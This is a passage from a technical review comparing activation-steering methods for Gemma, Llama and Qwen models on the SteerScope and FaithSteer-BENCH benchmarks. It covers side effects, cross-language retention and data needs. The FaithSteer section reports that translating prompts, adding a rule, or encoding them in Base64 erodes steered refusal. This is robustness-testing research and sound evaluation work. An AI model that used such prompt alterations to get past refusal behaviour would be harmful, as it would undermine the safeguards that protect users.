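Most of the results so far come from each method's inventors, who chose their own training data, baselines and measures. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods, including HyperSteer, FLAS and PSR, under shared conditions on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Their test suite, SteerScope, measures how strongly the intended concept appears and how much steering changes the rest of the model's behaviour. None of the 23 methods picks vectors from a bank, so the results are evidence about generators but not about bank-based systems such as IDEEA or DMAS.

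### How SteerScope measures side effects

SteerScope has 15 metrics. One is concept expression, which GPT-4o-mini rates from 0 to 2 as in AxBench. Three others measure transfer to other languages, the amount of training data a method needs, and how much its results depend on which examples the data contain. The remaining eleven measure side effects:

- Instructions and language: relevance to the user's instruction, fluency, and IFEval.
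- Knowledge and reasoning: MMLU, the SuperGLUE language tasks, and the easiest problems in the MATH collection.
- Truthfulness and bias: a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, and two scores from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes.
- Safety: how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, both from JailbreakBench.

For each side effect, Yang and colleagues subtract the score with steering from the score without it, then divide by the metric's range. They reverse the subtraction where a lower score is better. The combined side effect is the average of the eleven results. For example, if relevance falls by 0.44 on its scale from 0 to 2, the result for that metric is 0.22, which adds 0.02 to the average.

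Improvements count as negative losses, so they can hide damage. For example, a loss of 0.3 on one metric and gains of 0.1 on three others cancel out. Some weak vectors did raise the 2B model's MMLU score, and reversing these vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss.

Steering stays on in every test, so a vector for legal terminology also affects the model when it solves a math problem. An operator who can turn steering off for unrelated tasks would see less damage.

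Nearly all the methods used the same 500 AxBench concepts, with 72 contrastive pairs per concept written by DeepSeek-V3.2. Methods that steer a single layer used layer 20. The researchers tried up to 14 strengths per method to plot concept expression against side effects. For the language and data tests, they kept one strength per method, the one with the highest average AxBench score over all concepts. Using one strength for every concept puts single vectors at a disadvantage, because AxBench tunes most steering methods separately for each concept. HyperSteer can partly compensate by making some vectors longer than others.

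The ratings from the judge, GPT-4o-mini, are only moderately reliable. In a check for AxBench, five people each rated 30 steered answers. Their ratings correlated at 0.57 with each other and 0.58 with the judge's.

### Prompting remains hard to beat

In 2025, Wu and colleagues found that prompting outperformed every existing steering method on AxBench. Some newer methods have beaten prompting on AxBench, but prompting again does better on SteerScope's broader measures. On both models, no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than a written instruction without also having greater combined side effects.

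On English prompts, PSR at all layers raised the AxBench score more than prompting did, by 0.947 versus 0.844 on the 2B model and 1.180 versus 1.028 on the 9B model. This agrees with the favourable comparison that Heyman and Vandeputte reported. On the broader measures, however, PSR had a combined side effect of 0.11 on the 2B model and 0.12 on the 9B model.

Losses of relevance and fluency explain little of that damage. Judging by the English results in the tables below, they contributed about 0.025 to the combined side effect on the 2B model and 0.014 on the 9B model. The rest, roughly three quarters of the damage on the 2B model and nine tenths on the 9B model, was in knowledge, reasoning, safety and other areas that the AxBench score doesn't measure. These shares are approximate because the two tests used different prompts.

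Despite SteerScope's finding, prompting may not be best for every purpose. A written instruction has no strength setting, so it gives only one combination of concept expression and side effects. Someone who needs stronger expression can get it from steering, but with more damage. The finding also doesn't establish whether a method with slightly weaker expression has fewer side effects than prompting.

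The weighting of the eleven metrics makes little difference unless a few of them dominate. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. When all sets were equally likely, another method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects in fewer than 0.2 percent of draws. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, this happened in 11 percent of draws on the 2B model and 8 percent on the 9B model. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects should therefore compare those directly. False refusals are especially important to check separately, because on the 9B model the methods ranked quite differently on this metric than on most others.

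The effects of prompting also depend on how the instruction is worded. The main prompting baseline uses an instruction that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote for each concept. A simpler baseline uses an instruction to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense. On the 9B model, the simpler instruction raised concept expression by 1.453, compared with 1.084 for the tailored one. However, it lowered relevance by 0.514, compared with 0.038 for the tailored instruction and 0.442 for HyperSteer.

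A steering direction that changes with the activation does not always work well. ODESteer, which follows the gradient of a learned function, raised concept expression by only 0.04 on the 2B model and 0.05 on the 9B model. A mean difference fitted to randomly shuffled examples raised it by 0.03 on the 9B model.

### Prompts in other languages

Yang and colleagues tested unfamiliar prompts with 20 instructions for each of 50 concepts, in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They compared each steered answer with the unsteered model's answer in the same language, so that a model being weaker in Korean, for example, wouldn't make steering look worse. Retention is the average gain in AxBench score in the four other languages divided by the gain in English. On the 2B model, HyperSteer gained an average of 0.335 in the other languages and 0.584 in English, for a retention of 0.57.

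In the tables below, the first number in each pair is for English and the second is the average for the other languages. The results for Gemma 2 2B are:

| Method | Concept gain | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 → 1.029 | 0.111 → 0.197 | 0.014 → 0.016 | 1.00 |
| PSR, all layers | 1.312 → 1.339 | 0.484 → 0.585 | 0.068 → 0.047 | 0.92 |
| PSR, one layer | 0.784 → 0.664 | 0.592 → 0.524 | 0.377 → 0.344 | 0.82 |
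| ReFT-r1 | 0.683 → 0.671 | 0.319 → 0.562 | 0.206 → 0.395 | 0.66 |
| HyperSteer | 0.793 → 0.800 | 0.343 → 0.721 | 0.156 → 0.446 | 0.57 |
| Mean difference | 0.314 → 0.309 | 0.265 → 0.606 | 0.260 → 0.578 | 0.46 |
| FLAS | 1.061 → 0.465 | 0.671 → 0.572 | 0.146 → 0.281 | 0.43 |

HyperSteer expresses the concept as strongly in other languages as in English, but it loses more than twice as much relevance and nearly three times as much fluency. A test that measured only concept strength would not detect these larger losses.

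With FLAS, by contrast, the concept gain falls by more than half, and relevance drops slightly less than in English, perhaps because the steering has less effect overall. The FLAS network may not have learned suitable changes for text in other languages.

The results for Gemma 2 9B are better for both generators:

| Method | Concept gain | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
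| Prompting | 1.084 → 1.083 | 0.038 → 0.079 | 0.042 → 0.031 | 0.95 |
| PSR, all layers | 1.410 → 1.420 | 0.198 → 0.270 | 0.104 → 0.051 | 0.96 |
| PSR, one layer | 1.223 → 1.152 | 0.326 → 0.365 | 0.142 → 0.095 | 0.93 |
| Mean difference | 0.457 → 0.536 | 0.379 → 0.666 | 0.138 → 0.202 | 0.88 |
| HyperSteer | 1.246 → 1.317 | 0.442 → 0.820 | 0.092 → 0.199 | 0.76 |
| FLAS | 1.150 → 1.011 | 0.412 → 0.708 | 0.183 → 0.311 | 0.70 |
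| ReFT-r1 | 1.241 → 1.236 | 0.910 → 1.269 | 0.218 → 0.324 | 0.61 |

FLAS keeps most of its concept gain on the larger model, so its failure on the 2B model is not inherent to the method. HyperSteer's loss of relevance still grows by 0.38, the same amount as on the 2B model.

Much of this problem seems to come from how the steered model responds to the added vector in languages other than English, rather than from HyperSteer's generator having learned from activations on English prompts. The mean difference and ReFT-r1 add the same vector whatever the prompt, yet their losses of relevance also grow by 0.24 to 0.36.

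PSR avoids most of this extra damage, possibly because its strength is adaptive or because it is trained to copy a written instruction, which itself transfers well. SteerScope has no test that separates the two explanations.

Retention can also be misleading when the gain in English is small. On the 9B model, a linear probe had the highest retention, 1.23, but it raised the AxBench score by only 0.21 in English and 0.26 in the other languages. HyperSteer retained much less of its gain but still scored 0.70 above the unsteered model.

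### HyperSteer against a fixed direction

PSR at one layer makes a useful comparison with HyperSteer because it varies the strength but not the direction. Their concept gains in English are almost equal on both models, so differences in their AxBench scores come mainly from side effects. The table shows each method's gain in AxBench score:

| Model and prompts | HyperSteer | PSR, one layer |
|---|---|---|
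| 2B, English | 0.584 | 0.321 |
| 2B, other languages | 0.335 | 0.261 |
| 9B, English | 0.913 | 0.935 |
| 9B, other languages | 0.698 | 0.870 |

On the 2B model, HyperSteer does much less damage than PSR in English for the same gain in concept expression. In other languages, it damages relevance and fluency more than PSR does, but it also expresses the concept more strongly and is still slightly better overall. On the 9B model, the two methods are equal in English, and PSR is clearly better in other languages.

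Jin and colleagues found that average AxBench scores for individual concepts typically had a standard deviation of 0.24 to 0.36, so each average over 50 concepts has a standard error of 0.03 to 0.05. The 0.07 difference on the 2B model in other languages could therefore be due to chance, but the differences of 0.26 on the 2B model in English and 0.17 on the 9B model in other languages probably are not.

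These results don't isolate the effect of changing the direction for each prompt, because PSR trains a separate vector for every concept, while HyperSteer trains one network for all of them. They do show that a generator can perform as well as a fixed direction on familiar prompts but worse on unfamiliar ones.

SteerScope also tested a smaller version of HyperSteer, with only four generator layers and 500 training requests. Sun and colleagues found that reducing the generator to four layers lowered performance only slightly on familiar requests, but they did not test other languages.

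### Why FLAS beats prompting in one test and loses in the other

In their own paper, Jin and colleagues report that FLAS beats prompting on both Gemma models. In SteerScope, it trails prompting on both. The closest comparison uses requests that were in the training data:

| | Jin and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training requests | About 16,000 | 500 |
| Author of the training answers | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
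| Author of the prompting instructions | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Judge | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
| Strength of FLAS | T = 2 | Best of five values |
| Maximum answer length | 256 tokens | 128 tokens |
| FLAS, 2B and 9B | 1.025 and 1.185 | 0.615 and 0.854 |
| Prompting, 2B and 9B | 0.731 and 1.075 | 0.844 and 1.028 |

(The scores in the last column are gains over the unsteered model, so they are slightly lower than the AxBench scores themselves.)

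The reversal comes mostly from FLAS. Its result falls by 0.41 on the 2B model and 0.33 on the 9B model, while the result for prompting rises by 0.11 on one and falls by 0.05 on the other. The additional side effects that SteerScope measures can't explain the reversal, because FLAS already trails on the AxBench score. The steering strength can't explain it either, because choosing the best of five values should help FLAS.

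The most likely cause is the small number of training requests. SteerScope used 500, but in the paper by Jin and colleagues, FLAS overtook prompting only with somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500. Results in that paper also varied more between concepts with 500 requests (standard deviation 0.36) than with the full training set (0.24). However, the paper tested new requests, and FLAS may need fewer training requests to do well on ones it has already seen.

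The training answers may also affect the results. In SteerScope, FLAS learned from DeepSeek's answers, so it lost any advantage from resembling the judge's style. The shorter answers also leave less room to introduce a concept, although this applies to every method.

The two findings are therefore compatible. FLAS can beat prompting on the AxBench score after training on thousands of requests, but 500 don't seem to be enough. It is unknown whether the fully trained version also has few side effects on knowledge, reasoning and safety. Training FLAS on all 16,000 requests and running it through SteerScope would answer this.

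SteerScope also tested the generators only on requests from their training data, so it provides no evidence about new ones.

### How much training data each method needs

Yang and colleagues refitted the methods with 6, 12, 36 and 72 labelled answers per concept and compared the results with those from the full 144. On the 9B model, HyperSteer and the mean difference kept a relatively large share of their full effect with a few answers, while FLAS, ReFT-r1 and PSR at all layers needed more.

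A separate test used 24 answers per concept and repeated the fitting with five different samples. The table shows the average gain in AxBench score. The variation is the standard deviation between samples, averaged over concepts.

| Method | Gain, 2B | Variation, 2B | Gain, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.785 | 0 | 1.062 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.628 | 0.119 | 0.914 |
| HyperSteer | 0.251 | 0.092 | 0.714 |
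| PSR, one layer | 0.128 | 0.080 | 0.469 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.103 | 0.063 | 0.233 |
| FLAS | 0.053 | 0.049 | 0.171 |
| Mean difference | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.209 |
| Mean difference, shuffled examples | −0.017 | 0.034 | 0.007 |

With so few examples per request, HyperSteer did far better than FLAS, especially on the 9B model. With the full data, their scores on English prompts differed by only 0.06 on the 9B model, and FLAS was slightly ahead on the 2B model.

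HyperSteer trains on all the concepts together, however, so its full training set is much larger than 24 answers. The result doesn't mean that 24 answers are enough to build a generator for one behaviour. With 24 answers per concept, PSR at all layers gained more than HyperSteer on both models, and prompting, which needs no training examples, gained even more.

Low variation is a good sign only if the gain is large. On the 2B model, FLAS varied less between samples than HyperSteer, but its average gain was hardly larger than the variation. Even the vector fitted to shuffled examples had a variation of 0.034, so differences of that size can arise without real steering.

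### How fragile single vectors are

In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, a second independent benchmark, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how a single vector performs on altered prompts. They included no prompt-specific methods, only CAA, ITI and two methods based on principal component analysis. They chose each method's strength once and kept it for every later test, as an operator would have to do in practice. The tests used multiple-choice questions about eight behaviours.

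A method had to pass three checks: enough control on ordinary prompts, no more than a small loss of general ability, and enough control on altered prompts. The researchers published results of all three checks for CAA and ITI on refusal in four models. Both methods failed the first check on every model. CAA passed the second on every model, but ITI failed it on all four, lowering accuracy on general tests by 5 to 11 percentage points.

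The alterations included translating the question into Chinese, adding a rule that the model must always side with humans, and encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. The table shows the average probability of the wanted answer for CAA on refusal:

| Model | No steering | CAA | CAA, Chinese | CAA, added rule | CAA, Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
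| Llama 2 13B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Adding a rule or translating the prompt can erase the gain from steering in some models but not others. When the questions are encoded in Base64, every model scores close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing between two answers. The models may be unable to read the encoded questions, in which case no steering method could help.

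Ding and colleagues measure robustness as the probability on altered prompts divided by the probability on ordinary ones, and they require a ratio of at least 0.8 in the worst case. Unlike SteerScope, this ratio doesn't account for how the unsteered model does on the altered prompts. It also favours methods that have a low probability on ordinary prompts. Only CAA on Gemma 7B passed, with a ratio of 0.48/0.58 = 0.83, although 0.48 is no better than guessing. On Llama 2 7B, CAA had a higher probability on altered prompts, 0.51, but failed because its probability on ordinary prompts was 0.77.

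More encouragingly, fitting CAA or ITI to a tenth of the examples changed the refusal results by no more than 0.03. This is consistent with SteerScope's finding that the mean difference keeps much of its effect with little data.

### Symptoms, causes and checks

The table lists the faults that appeared in these two benchmarks. The causes are the most plausible explanations and need checking in each case.

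| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The concept survives in another language, but answers drift off topic (HyperSteer, ReFT-r1) | The model copes less well with the same push in that language | Compare with the unsteered model in each language, then lower the strength |
| The concept fades in another language (FLAS on the 2B model) | The generator has not learned suitable changes for that language | Add training prompts in that language and test on new ones |
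| A generator falls well short of its published score (FLAS) | Too few training requests | Train on increasing numbers of requests and see whether the score is still rising |
| The AxBench score is high, but other abilities suffer (PSR at all layers) | Steering also acts on tasks that don't need it | Test knowledge, reasoning and safety with steering on, then switch it off where it isn't needed |
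| The gain nearly disappears with few examples (FLAS) | The method needs more data per request | Refit on several samples and compare with a vector from shuffled examples |
| The direction changes with the activation, but the concept hardly appears (ODESteer) | The learned function recognises the concept but gives a poor direction for producing it | Compare with a vector from shuffled examples at several strengths |
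| Retention looks good, but steering has little effect (the linear probe, CAA on Gemma 7B) | The starting score was low | Compare with the unsteered model on the same altered prompts |
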